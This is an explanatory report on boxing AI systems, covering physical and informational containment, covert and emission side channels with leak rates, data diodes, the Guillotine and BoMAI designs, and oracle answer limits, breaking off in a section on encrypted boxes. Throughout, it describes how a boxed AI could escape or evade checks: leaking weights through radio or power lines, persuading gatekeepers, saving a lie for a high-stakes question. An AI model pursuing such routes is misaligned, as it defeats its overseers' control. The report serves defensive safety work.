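# Physical and informational boxing of AI systems, and why a box should not be the only safeguard

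## What boxing is, and the two kinds of box

Boxing an AI system means limiting what it can affect by restricting its contact with the world, whatever its goals are. A computer with no network connection in a guarded room is boxed, and so is a program whose settings prevent it from opening web pages. Developers box a system because they cannot be sure what it would do if left free. Boxing is also called containment or confinement, and Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), who proposed guidelines for containment software, use all three terms as keywords. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines boxing as arranging a powerful system's environment so that it interacts with the outside as little as possible.

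Boxing is usually classified using a scheme from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about AI far more capable than the best human minds. Bostrom divided the ways of controlling such a system into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists all his methods in a table. The capability control methods are boxing, incentives (making the system depend on rewards that people control), stunting (giving it slower hardware or poorer data) and tripwires (triggers that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous). The motivation selection methods are writing ethical principles into the system, teaching it to stay within certain constraints, giving it a procedure for choosing better moral rules, and adding AI to something already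 benign, such as a human brain.

These methods overlap. Danaher, who summarised Bostrom's chapter for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank), found the heading "incentives" confusing because it seems to overlap with motivation selection. He also thought that stunting a system by limiting its data comes close to boxing it. His sketch of an AI system helps distinguish boxing from the other methods. A typical system has sensors that take in information, a processor that works on it, and actuators that let the system act, for example by moving an arm or putting text on a screen. Boxing restricts the sensors and actuators but leaves the processor, and any goals at work in it, unchanged.

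Boxing therefore requires no theory of what the system wants, but it also does nothing to make the system safe outside the box. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, compares capability control to slowing down AI research, because both gain time for a better solution without providing one. The guide concedes that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled system might still do useful work or help people reach a more stable situation.

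### Bostrom's two kinds of containment

Bostrom divided boxing into physical and informational containment. Both concern channels, meaning any path by which information or influence passes between the system and the outside, including a person who reads the system's output.

In Bostrom's account, physical containment prevents the system from interacting with the world except through a few restricted outputs that its builders chose. The builders keep robotic arms and other machinery out of the system's reach, since it could use them to build a device that breaches the box. They also put a metal mesh, known as a Faraday cage, around the hardware to block radio signals, because moving electrons give off radio waves and even a computer without a transmitter might affect a nearby receiver. Bostrom's wider point was that this precaution is easy to overlook until someone mentions it, and nobody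 knows how many others like it have yet to be identified.

Informational containment restricts what information may leave the box. The obvious step is to keep the system off communications networks, because a system that can send messages may get people to act for it even if it has no machinery of its own. The system can still communicate with the people who run it, whom Bostrom called gatekeepers. They read its output or decide what it may do. The builders can narrow this channel too, by allowing only plain text or, at the extreme, only yes-or-no answers.

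### The parts of a box, and what goes inside

The simplest part of a physical box is the air gap, which means that the machine has no wired or wireless connection to other networks. An air gap removes the ordinary route for data, but it does not stop the heat, sound and radio waves that any working computer gives off.

Informational boxes use more parts. A sandbox is a restricted software environment in which a program runs. Web browsers use one to run a page's code without giving that code full access to the user's computer. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares real hardware with other virtual machines, and software keeps them separate. Rutgers University's course notes on containment place sandboxes and virtual machines in a series of layers, with isolation built into the hardware beneath them.

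A virtual machine confines more than a sandbox does, because it encloses a whole operating system. If a program or even the operating system inside it goes wrong, the damage stays in the simulated computer. But as Rutgers University tells its students, a compromised virtual machine puts an organisation in much the same position as a compromised physical machine on its premises, because either can attack the other systems around it. Operators therefore restrict what a virtual machine can reach over the network, often with an allowlist, which names the only outside destinations that a boxed system may contact.

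The channels a box needs depend on the system inside it. An oracle only answers questions, so it can work through a single channel that carries questions in and answers out. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines this design as a way to use a very capable system without letting it act in the world, and concludes that even this narrow design presents considerable difficulties. An agent takes actions to complete a task, such as running code or using websites, and needs a channel for every tool it uses.

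### Two ways to draw the line

Boxes can be divided into physical and informational in two ways. One is by the means that the builders use, with steel and distance counted as physical and software and rules as informational. Bostrom instead divided them by function. His physical containment closes paths that nobody intended to leave open, and his informational containment limits the paths that people intend to use. A box can be physical by one division and informational by the other, so there are four combinations.

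| | Closes unintended paths | Limits the intended path |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and distance | A metal mesh that blocks radio waves | A text-only terminal, wired to the machine, as its sole output |
| Software and rules | A virtual machine that keeps a program out of its neighbours' memory | A rule that the system may answer only yes or no |

Both divisions classify the top left and bottom right cells the same way, but they classify the other two differently. They also differ on disconnecting a network cable. This is a physical act, but Bostrom counted keeping a system off the internet as informational containment, since a network link is a route meant for messages. A virtual machine is the opposite case. It is software, but much of what it does is close paths that nobody meant to open.

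This report distinguishes the two kinds of box by how they confine an AI system. Physical boxing blocks the exchange of matter and energy with the outside, except through paths that someone deliberately built. Informational boxing leaves physical connections in place and uses software, rules or protocols to restrict what information may pass through them. An air gap is therefore a physical box. A sandbox or virtual machine on connected hardware is an informational box, however well built, because only software blocks the connection.

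This dividing line is useful because physical and informational boxes fail differently. If a cable runs to the machine, a programming error or a wrong setting can open the path without anyone entering the room, whereas if there is no cable or radio, someone has to bring a connection in. A system can have both kinds of box. If a machine sits behind an air gap and its operators accept only yes or no from it, the air gap is a physical box and the rule about answers is an informational restriction on the one remaining path.

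### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before AI systems needed boxing. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer can stop the program from reading files it doesn't need. But the program needs some data to do its job, and it may pass that data on to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem. He noted that a leak is worse than a wrong result in one respect, because unlike a wrong result, it generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

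Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places such as files, where the program can write something that another program reads later. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. His example was the bill for the service, which the service's owner has to see and where the program could encode a little information. He called the third kind covert channels, which are paths that were never intended to carry information but that a program can use to send it. For instance, a program can vary how heavily it loads a shared computer, and another program can notice the change. Such a channel may be slow and noisy, but Lampson observed that methods from information theory can get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero. Specialists now commonly count storage channels as covert too. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer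 Security*, a set of university lecture slides, adds the examples of power consumption and timing, where a program conveys information through when something happens.

Forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but Lampson judged this "quite impractical", because even routine operating system services can leak information. He proposed a set of weaker rules instead. If a confined program calls another program, the second must be either trusted or confined as well. The customer, not the program, must determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, the owner could publish prices from which the customer works out the amount in advance. For system load, the operating system would have to hold the program to a set pattern by slowing it down or generating dummy activity. Lampson expected this to be resource-intensive, so for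 customers who could tolerate some leakage he offered the less demanding alternative of limiting how much information a covert channel can carry.

He was hopeful because the number of channels in a system is large but finite, so a designer can in principle list and block each one. But he thought it unlikely that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Four decades later, Bostrom raised the same worry about hardware in his remark about the metal mesh.

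Boxing an AI system is a wider problem than Lampson's in two respects. First, his program leaks data to an owner who is waiting for it, whereas a boxed AI system may have no accomplice and no secrets. The concern is any influence it has, including an answer that leads its reader to do something unwise. Second, Lampson's most effective rule fails on the legitimate channel, which is the reason people build the system. A customer can calculate a bill beforehand and so leave the program no room to encode anything in it. Nobody can do that with an oracle's answers, because anyone who could work them out beforehand would not need the oracle.

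Closing that channel as well would isolate the system completely, which Bostrom pointed out would make it rather useless. He added that the isolation ends as soon as anyone observes the system. An observer can learn something from its power consumption, its memory use and the traces left after a shutdown, and a system that anticipated the observer could shape all of these.

### One model in two boxes

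Suppose a company runs the same model, which answers questions about chemistry, in two different arrangements. In the first, the model runs on a server that sits in a locked room and has no network connection. An employee types questions and reads answers at a terminal attached to the server. In the second, the model runs in a virtual machine rented from a cloud provider. An allowlist lets the virtual machine contact only two destinations: the company's website, where customers type questions and read answers, and a store of software updates.

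| Path | Server in a locked room | Virtual machine with an allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | No link exists. Drives that staff carry in and out remain a path. | A link exists. Software blocks every destination except the two on the list. |
| Emissions | Walls and distance weaken them. Without shielding, some still get out. | The allowlist has no effect on them. The provider controls who can come near the hardware. |
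| Shared hardware | No outsider's programs run on the server. | Other customers' programs may use the same processor and memory, with software between them. |
| Reader of the answers | The employee reads whatever the model produces. | Customers read whatever the model produces. |

Much of the difference lies in whom the company has to rely on. In the locked room, it relies on its own staff not to connect a cable or a phone and to be careful with what they carry through the door. In the cloud, it relies on the provider's software, the provider's staff, and whoever wrote the allowlist. Under Lampson's rule about calling other programs, the company must either trust or confine each destination on that list, because each is a program that the model can reach. If the store of updates can contact the wider internet and will pass on what it receives, the model has far more ways out than the two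 entries on the allowlist.

Sharing hardware is harder to judge. The provider's software prevents the model from reading other customers' memory, but they all still share a processor, as in Lampson's example of system load. Each customer could be given a fixed portion of the machine, but according to a Stanford University lecture on isolation, dividing resources this way leads to poor performance, so strong isolation without a large slowdown is a difficult engineering problem. The server in the locked room avoids this problem because no other customers use it.

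The bottom row of the table is nearly the same for both. The Alignment Forum's entry *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists two challenges for any box: preventing the system from interacting with the world, and preventing it from convincing someone to let it out. Moving the model from the cloud to the locked room helps a good deal with the first. It helps with the second only because fewer people read the answers and the company can choose and train those readers. A wrong or manipulative answer about chemistry reads the same in either setup, and an employee who reads it in the locked room can act on it after work.

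## The case for physically isolating the machine

Physical boxing removes connections that software would otherwise have to block. If a machine shares a network or a processor with outside systems, the software separating them must work correctly every time. Large programs usually contain undiscovered flaws, and a very capable AI system might find them before its owners do.

Owners of valuable computers already reason this way about human attackers. According to *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026), they use air gaps against zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws the defenders do not yet know about. The defenders do not have to find the flaw first, because in theory an attacker who cannot communicate with a device cannot exploit any flaw in it.

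Processors now enforce some of this separation themselves, which is an argument for sharing hardware. *Airlock* (2026), for example, proposes running an AI agent and the supervisor that polices it in two virtual machines. The processor would keep them apart even if the agent took over the operating system beneath them. This would help, because an agent that takes over its supervisor can ignore the rules and alter the logs. Escape would be harder but still possible, because the shared operating system would still allocate resources and schedule work, and the protection would hold only against attacks that the particular processor can resist.

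### The layers of a physical box

An air gap leaves other paths open, so a serious physical box has more layers. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a specification for AI companies that includes most of these layers. It is meant to defend against a state's best hackers, with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. They also count a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from its developer's) as a kind of insider threat, because it might try to copy itself out. They expect defences against states to largely work against such a model too, but their first draft has no measures specific to it.

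The innermost layer is the absence of network hardware. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit every external network connection and every wireless device in the protected area. This stops ordinary traffic in both directions, such as an outsider's attack or a model's request to a website. However, their air gap may enclose several distant sites that exchange encrypted data, and they leave open whether anyone can secure such long links against a state.

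Most isolated machines still need some data from outside, and one-way links can deliver it. A data diode is a device that can physically send data in only one direction, for instance through a modified optical fibre. A firewall can also restrict traffic to one direction, but it uses software rules that an attacker can rewrite by exploiting a flaw in the firewall. A diode that points inwards lets staff send data to a boxed system, but the system cannot reply over that link. If the diode points outwards, results can leave but outsiders cannot send anything in over it. Neither arrangement allows a conversation, which needs traffic both ways.

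Thiergart and colleagues add a hardware-enforced speed limit for links that must carry data out. The limit is meant to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights are usually far larger than the model's answers, so a slow enough link can carry the answers but would take impractically long to carry the weights. This works even if every other safeguard fails, provided that the model is much larger than its useful output.

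Shielding and power filtering limit signals that escape without a data link. Shielding, such as Bostrom's metal mesh, weakens radio waves. Filters on the power supply prevent someone further along the line from inferring what the machine is doing from the electricity it draws. Ordinary data centres probably lack these protections. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions outside classified sites.

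Guarded rooms keep people from attaching a device to the machine or placing a receiver close to it. Thiergart and colleagues specify continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, and entrances with two interlocking doors. They also require at least two authorised people to be present at all times.

Another layer controls what those people carry in and out. Incoming data waits in a physically separate area while software screens it for malicious content, and people review whatever the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this screening is a weak point, because nobody can yet reliably detect malicious content prepared by a sophisticated attacker.

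The last layer is a physical shut-off, which cuts the machine's power or its cables. It can limit how long a failure lasts, but it does not prevent one.

### The Guillotine design

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) combined several of these layers in a design for computers that run dangerous AI models. The attacker in their threat model is the AI itself, which has finished training, is answering requests, and may escape by accident or on purpose. They were especially concerned about a model that studies its enclosure for weaknesses or repeatedly improves itself. Their design relies on the hardware, the supervising software and a separate program that detects misbehaviour, but only partly on the human administrators.

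On an ordinary cloud server, a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart) runs on the same processor as the programs it supervises, and it leaves traces there that those programs may be able to detect. Guillotine gives the hypervisor and the model separate processor cores and separate memory. No wiring leads from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor's cores can pause the model, read and change its memory, and cut its power. They also prevent the model from adding runnable code to its own memory, which is meant to stop it from rewriting itself.

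A model on Guillotine has no direct access to networks, disks or graphics processors. It leaves each request in a small area of shared memory, and the hypervisor examines the request and carries it out if it is reasonable. The hypervisor can therefore record or block everything that passes. Mickens and colleagues think engineers could keep this hypervisor simple and prove mathematically that it is correct, because it has less to do than a normal one.

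The physical part of the design comes into play when something goes wrong. Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Standard | It can exchange any data through the monitored routes. |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or records more of its activity. |
| Severed | It loses all routes to the outside but stays powered, so that staff can examine it. |
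| Offline | All the cores lose power, and machinery disconnects the network and power cables. |
| Decapitation | Machinery damages the cables, so that people must replace them before a restart. |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware and the systems around it. |

Seven administrators control these levels. Any three can tighten the isolation, but five must agree to loosen it, so a model that manipulated four of them still could not get its restrictions relaxed. The supervising software can move the model to a stricter level but never a looser one. The hypervisor and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals, and if either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline.

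Guillotine is a proposal from a 2025 paper that describes no working machine and reports no tests. The design would need processors with a different internal layout from ordinary ones. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that their discussion is speculative, because the kind of AI they want to contain did not exist when they wrote.

Guillotine also does not fully isolate the model in its standard setting. A physical barrier separates the model from its supervisor, but the model can still reach networks through the supervisor's software, so that part of the design is an informational box. The cables are disconnected only after the detector raises an alarm or three administrators decide to act. An air gap has the advantage of working even if nobody notices a problem.

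### Emissions

An air gap does not block the machine's emissions, and *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) points out that researchers have catalogued ways to make isolated computers leak information through these emissions. How much this matters depends on how fast the information leaks and whether the owners can slow it down.

The best figures come from a survey of a related problem, MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In the survey's scenario, countries have agreed to limit what AI chips may do. Inspectors monitor a data centre's data cables, and its owner may try to send data around the monitors, even by hiding equipment in the servers. The attacker is therefore a human organisation, possibly a state, and it loses if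 the inspectors catch it even once.

The table gives approximate speeds from the survey. Some come from experiments and others are MIRI's estimates.

| Path | Bits per second | Does the sender need added equipment? | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves | Hundreds of thousands at close range | No | Metal enclosure and jamming |
| Power cables | About a thousand, or millions with added equipment | Only for the higher speed | Filters and added noise |
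| Optical fibre | Millions | Yes | Inspectors' own equipment relays the signal |
| Sound in air | Hundreds of thousands over a few metres | Yes | Metal panels and inspection |
| Sound in solids | Millions through several centimetres of steel | Yes | Air between racks and vibration-absorbing mounts |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of thousands | Yes | Grounding and a break in the water column |
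| Magnetic fields | A hundred or fewer | No, at the lowest speeds | None, because they are so slow |

MIRI's defences work by reducing what a leak can carry, which was also Lampson's fallback for covert channels that nobody could close completely. The calculation uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the largest number of bits per second a channel can carry, B is the width of the frequency band it uses, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. Walls and filters reduce S, while jammers increase N. The inspectors know the pattern of their own jamming, so they can subtract it and still listen for a hidden signal.

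By the Shannon–Hartley formula, limiting a leak over a one-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second requires a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. MIRI cites tests in which some existing enclosures weakened radio signals by a factor of ten billion over a wide range of frequencies. This would be harder to achieve with an enclosure for AI servers, because it needs openings for air, power and data.

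According to the survey, a leak of a few thousand bits per second is acceptable because a model's weights are so large. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. The fastest radio leak in the survey carried about 100,000 bits per second through a concrete wall, and at that speed copying the same model would take about two months.

MIRI estimates that the parts for this protection would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight server racks, or roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections would cost extra. Dismantling ten racks could destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars, and would be likely to reveal tampering only if it were widespread. Even if inspectors found every hidden device in the racks they opened, checking ten racks at random would give them about an 89% chance of discovering tampering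 that affected a fifth of all racks, but only about 10% if it affected one in a hundred.

Some of these findings apply to a boxed AI system, which is in one respect easier to secure. A system that can only run software cannot install equipment such as an ultrasonic transmitter, so unless a person helps it or a supplier has tampered with the hardware, it can only use leaks that need no added equipment. Of these, MIRI would deal with radio waves and power cables first. A leak also needs a receiver within range. For the fastest radio leak, that range was about three metres when the computer had an ordinary metal case, and guards can keep strangers further away than that.

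The AI case is harder in other respects. The owner in MIRI's scenario is afraid of getting caught, and nobody knows whether the same threat would restrain an AI system. The tolerance for small leaks is also less reassuring, because 5,000 bits is enough for roughly 100 words of plain text, and that much could leak every second. Defences this strong would do much to prevent a model from copying itself out, but would not stop it from sending a short message to someone listening.

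The survey's evidence is also preliminary, because it came from three weeks of research and nobody had built the example defence it describes. MIRI expects that the parties to an agreement would want to build a prototype and attack it before relying on the design.

### Removable media

The best-known breach of an air gap was by Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, and the worm, which did not use emissions, probably reached them on a USB drive that someone carried in. Its developers had programmed the attack in advance, so nobody had to direct it remotely.

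*Reachability, Not Observation* explains why an ordinary inspection would miss this problem. An inspector who counts a machine's network links can correctly find none even when drives and other media cross the gap by many separate routes. The owner needs to know how many of those routes there are.

But the owner can control these routes in a way that nobody can control a software flaw. Staff carry the media, so the owner can decide what crosses the gap and when, and can keep the number of routes small. *Reachability, Not Observation* finds that the remaining exposure comes from undeclared routes and from inspections that happen too late. For a boxed AI system, staff could also adopt a rule that any drive brought into the room never leaves it. This would close drives as a way out, though malware like Stuxnet could still get in on one.

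Owners often lack this discipline, however. O'Brien (2026), in *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity*, describes how data centres use air gaps to protect the networks that control critical equipment. He reports that operators often cross the gap to share data or carry out maintenance, using USB drives, software interfaces or web-based remote-access portals. Once a portal is in place, the network is no longer isolated, and flaws in the portal's software matter again. This doesn't refute the argument about absent wires, but an owner who needs the connection will eventually install one.

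### The people who enter and leave

Somebody must still maintain the machine and read its output, and that person is also a channel. The usual precautions are those that protect secrets from dishonest staff. Thiergart and colleagues require background checks, escorts for visitors, and joint approval by two people for critical operations. Mickens and colleagues add regular hardware inspections, partly to look for new equipment that a model might have persuaded a technician to install. These measures make it harder for one careless or corrupt person to open the box, but they help less if the system persuades everyone involved.

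*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes sealing a person in with the machine. Its design, the boxed myopic agent (BoMAI), uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. A sufficiently capable system could earn the highest reward by seizing control of the reward itself, and power over people would help it do so. BoMAI is meant to be built so that such power would not help it earn more reward.

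BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator is there to judge tasks that no program can score, such as constructing a good argument, and Cohen and colleagues do not count that presence as a safety measure. The work takes place in episodes of m steps. At step j of an episode, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

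r(j) + r(j+1) + … + r(m−1)

where each r is the reward at one step. No reward from a later episode appears in the sum. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns 0.

BoMAI could influence the world only through the operator, who cannot leave the room until all the rewards for that episode are final. Events outside therefore cannot increase the sum of those rewards, and a plan to gain power there would succeed too late to count. The room confines the agent, as any box does, but it also changes what the agent has reason to do.

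This works only if the agent's beliefs are also right. BoMAI learns a model of the world from experience, and it could learn to treat its reward as a number in the computer's memory. It might then expect to gain by getting the operator to do something after leaving the room that would change that number. Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising models of the world that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory gets an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Since tracking the outside world as well as the room should take more memory, a small β favours models in which the outside world stays frozen until the episode ends.

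They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually plans only with models in which influencing the outside brings no reward. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the models that BoMAI considers.
- Every sufficiently accurate model in which outside influence pays off needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
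- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.

Little evidence supports the assumption about memory. Cohen and colleagues checked a small set of game-playing and control programs and found that those for larger environments tended to use more memory, but they did not claim the result was conclusive.

Cohen and colleagues sketched a physical design to meet the assumption about the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal mesh around the outside. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and explosives destroy the whole structure. They considered the operator's job much safer than a coal miner's. They thought a large company could afford the room, but they did not fully solve how to suppress vibrations in the solid support that holds up the glass box. The design also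 assumes that information cannot travel in some way unknown to physics, and that the operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only their body and clothes.

BoMAI is far from practical because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, which no computer can do. The proof also covers only what happens eventually. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside to make elaborate plans. The guarantee also depends on both the algorithm and the room. If a company put a different AI system in the same room, the walls would still block its signals, but the proof would not apply to its incentives.

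The operator also leaves at the end of each episode with whatever BoMAI has written. BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator, so a persuasive wrong answer can score as well as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this fault by trial and error, such as by asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. That is reasonable if the first wrong answer does little damage, but the operator, like the employee in the locked room, can act on that answer after leaving.

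## The case for controlling what information passes

An AI system is useful only through its outputs, so its owners have to leave at least one channel open. If the physical box works, most of the remaining danger lies in that channel. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to *Thinking inside the box*, recommends physical isolation in every case. According to the paper, a well-designed physical box can be expected to prevent every escape except by social engineering, which means manipulating people. Informational boxing is meant to control the messages the system would use to do this.

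Owners can also fit rules about messages to the task, whereas a metal mesh is the same for every question. They can allow only yes-or-no answers on a dangerous subject and whole paragraphs on a harmless one. The same applies to agents. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, the AI company Anthropic's account of how it restricts its own models, a business can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can also change the data.

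A third argument is that groups with opposed values may find it easier to agree on an oracle than on an autonomous AI. Each group would want an autonomous AI to follow its own values, but *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests that they could all accept the same description of a safe oracle, which stays in its box and answers accurately. The argument is most convincing for factual questions. On a question such as how a country should reform its taxes, people with different values will also disagree about which answer is accurate.

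### Restricting an oracle's answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an oracle that is physically isolated and also restricted in what it may output. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a version in which the owners limit each answer to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". A system with only these three answers needs much longer to manipulate anyone than one that can write paragraphs. The owners also reset the system after each run, which prevents some plans that would take many answers to complete. They can run it inside nested virtual machines, so that if it broke out of one, it would only reach the next.

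The owners can then check a random sample of the answers. They ask only questions that people could solve given enough time, and they choose the sample after the system has answered every question, so it cannot behave well only when it expects a check. If they check 1,000 answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. This is good evidence of ordinary reliability, but a system that lied once in 100,000 answers would still pass the check 99% of the time. If it saved that lie for the question where it would do the most harm, the check would probably miss it.

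Another check is to ask several oracles the same question and prevent them from communicating. A lie succeeds only if they all tell the same one, which is unlikely if their designs and goals are quite different. Copies of one model would provide much less protection, since they might all tell the same lie.

An oracle could still steer people through the content of its answers. For example, a forecast can come true because investors read it and act on it. The counterfactual oracle is meant to remove the incentive for this. Suppose the question is what a share will cost next week. After the oracle has answered, a random device decides whether anyone will see the answer. If nobody will, a program stores the answer, compares it with the real price a week later and gives the oracle a score. If people do see the answer, the oracle gets no score, so it would gain nothing by writing a forecast to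 move the market.

The design works only for questions where a program can score the answer without a person reading it. It also assumes that the oracle is trying to maximise the score, which an informational box alone does nothing to ensure.

### Counting the bits

The preference for short answers has a mathematical basis. One bit is a choice between two possibilities, so an answer of n bits can be one of at most 2^n messages. A choice among three answers carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A probability given to three decimal places has about 1,000 possible values and carries about 10 bits. If a system gives k answers of b bits each, the number of possible transcripts is at most

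2^b × 2^b × … × 2^b = 2^(kb)

The total number of bits is therefore k × b, and frequent short answers can add up to as much as one long one.

Suppose a system chooses one of eight options each day. Each choice carries 3 bits, because 8 = 2^3, so a year of choices carries 365 × 3 = 1,095 bits. That is enough for about 20 words of ordinary text, too few to contain the full design of anything complicated. But a year allows 2^1,095, or about 4 × 10^329, possible sequences of answers, far too many for the owners to consider in advance as they can the eight possible answers for one day.

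The count has to include everything a reader might notice. If the system can also stay silent, it has nine options a day instead of eight, and the total for the year rises to about 1,157 bits. If it can answer in any minute of a given hour, the choice of minute carries almost 6 bits, nearly twice as much as the answer itself. The owners can remove both of these channels by releasing every answer at a fixed time and substituting a default answer if none arrives. This is Lampson's remedy of holding a program to a set pattern.

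Limiting how much data a machine can send works best when the thing that must not leave is large. If a model's weights fill a one-terabyte file (1,000 gigabytes) and the machine can send only one gigabyte a day, copying the file out takes 1,000 days, or almost three years. Greater intelligence does not raise the limit, but a system that could compress the file to half its size would need only 500 days. The limit must also cover all the machine's links together, because ten links that each allowed a gigabyte a day would reduce the time to 100 days.

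Thiergart and colleagues based their speed limit on the same calculation. But a gigabyte holds more than 150 million words of plain text, so this daily limit would hardly affect what the system could say to people.

### How much harm one bit can do

The number of bits a system can send limits how finely it can steer events. If its readers respond to each message in a fixed way, n bits let it choose among at most 2^n courses of action. It cannot convey a detailed plan with a single yes or no unless someone outside has already prepared it.

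The amount of harm is a different matter. Let M be the set of messages the system may send, r(m) the reader's action after receiving message m, and H(a) the harm that an action a causes. The most harm the system can do with one answer is

max H(r(m)), taken over every m in M

A smaller M reduces this maximum only if the owners have removed the message that leads to the worst action. Suppose the staff of a chemical plant ask an oracle which of eight pumps to service first. If the pumps can safely be serviced in any order, the worst three-bit answer does little damage. But if the staff ask whether a valve is safe to open, a false "yes" could cause an explosion with only one bit. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) examines the related danger that several AI agents might use a limited channel to send whatever information would do the most harm.

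The owners therefore need to control r as well as M. Before asking a question, they can write down what they will do after each possible answer and make sure that every action is acceptable. This protects them as long as they keep to the list. If someone starts looking for patterns across months of answers, they are responding to the whole transcript, and the system again has 2^(kb) possible messages to choose from.

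### Yampolskiy's levels and safe questions

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) combined rules like these into a protocol. The singularity is a hypothetical period in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people, and the philosopher David Chalmers had raised the problem of making it leakproof. Yampolskiy defined an AI confinement problem, reviewed existing solutions and proposed a more secure environment that would still let people benefit from the system.

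The proposal includes a scale of communication levels. As *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes it, each higher level restricts inputs and outputs more. Users start at a high level and gradually move down until they find the one that suits their purpose. A company with a chemistry model might at first accept only yes-or-no answers to questions from a fixed list. If that went well, it could allow a number, later a sentence, and eventually free text.

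If the owners start with strict limits on communication, early mistakes are likely to be small, and the owners learn how much communication the task needs. But good behaviour at one level is limited evidence about the next, because a looser level gives the system new options. The owners can return to a stricter level after a bad answer, but people will already have read it.

For the strict end of the scale, Yampolskiy proposed "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without the system. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test, and no reason to prefer either. The system answers with a single bit, indicating which to try first. If the answer is wrong, the cure arrives three years late, as it would after an unlucky guess.

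The cancer example also shows when counting bits does limit harm. Suppose that the owners could replace the system's answer with a random one. A random n-bit message matches whichever message the system would have sent with probability 1/2^n, so

P(disaster with the system's answer) ≤ 2^n × P(disaster with a random answer)

If a random choice between the two cures has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a hostile system can raise that chance to at most two in a million. With eight options, the limit is eight in a million. With 20 bits, which allow just over a million options, the limit is greater than one, so it guarantees nothing. The limit is also useless for the valve, because opening a valve at random is already dangerous.

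Safe questions have two practical weaknesses. Few important questions have a short list of possible answers that are all known beforehand to be acceptable. And if the system's answers are good, its owners may gradually relax the rules until the questions are no longer safe.

Yampolskiy also proposes that simple programs with no power to release the system handle all contact with it, so that it has nobody to persuade. In role-playing experiments described on the Alignment Forum, people acting as a boxed AI talked some gatekeepers into freeing them. But the simple programs may have flaws that a capable system could exploit, and somebody still has to use the system's answers.

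His own claims for the protocol were modest. In *The AI containment problem*, published by the Institute of Art and Ideas, he considers long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. He also points out that rules about answers do not cover covert channels, such as a cooling fan that a system could use to send signals.

### Christiano's cryptographic box

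Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a box that would make even covert channels useless. The AI system would run entirely in encrypted form, so the computer running it could not reveal what the system was doing.

The design depends on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. With an ordinary cipher, as *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* explains, doubling an encrypted number and then decrypting the result gives gibberish. With a homomorphic cipher, the result can be twice the original number. If E encrypts a value and D decrypts it, the cipher provides two operations on encrypted values, ⊕ and ⊗, such that

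D(E(a) ⊕ E(b)) = a + b

D(E(a) ⊗ E(b)) = a × b

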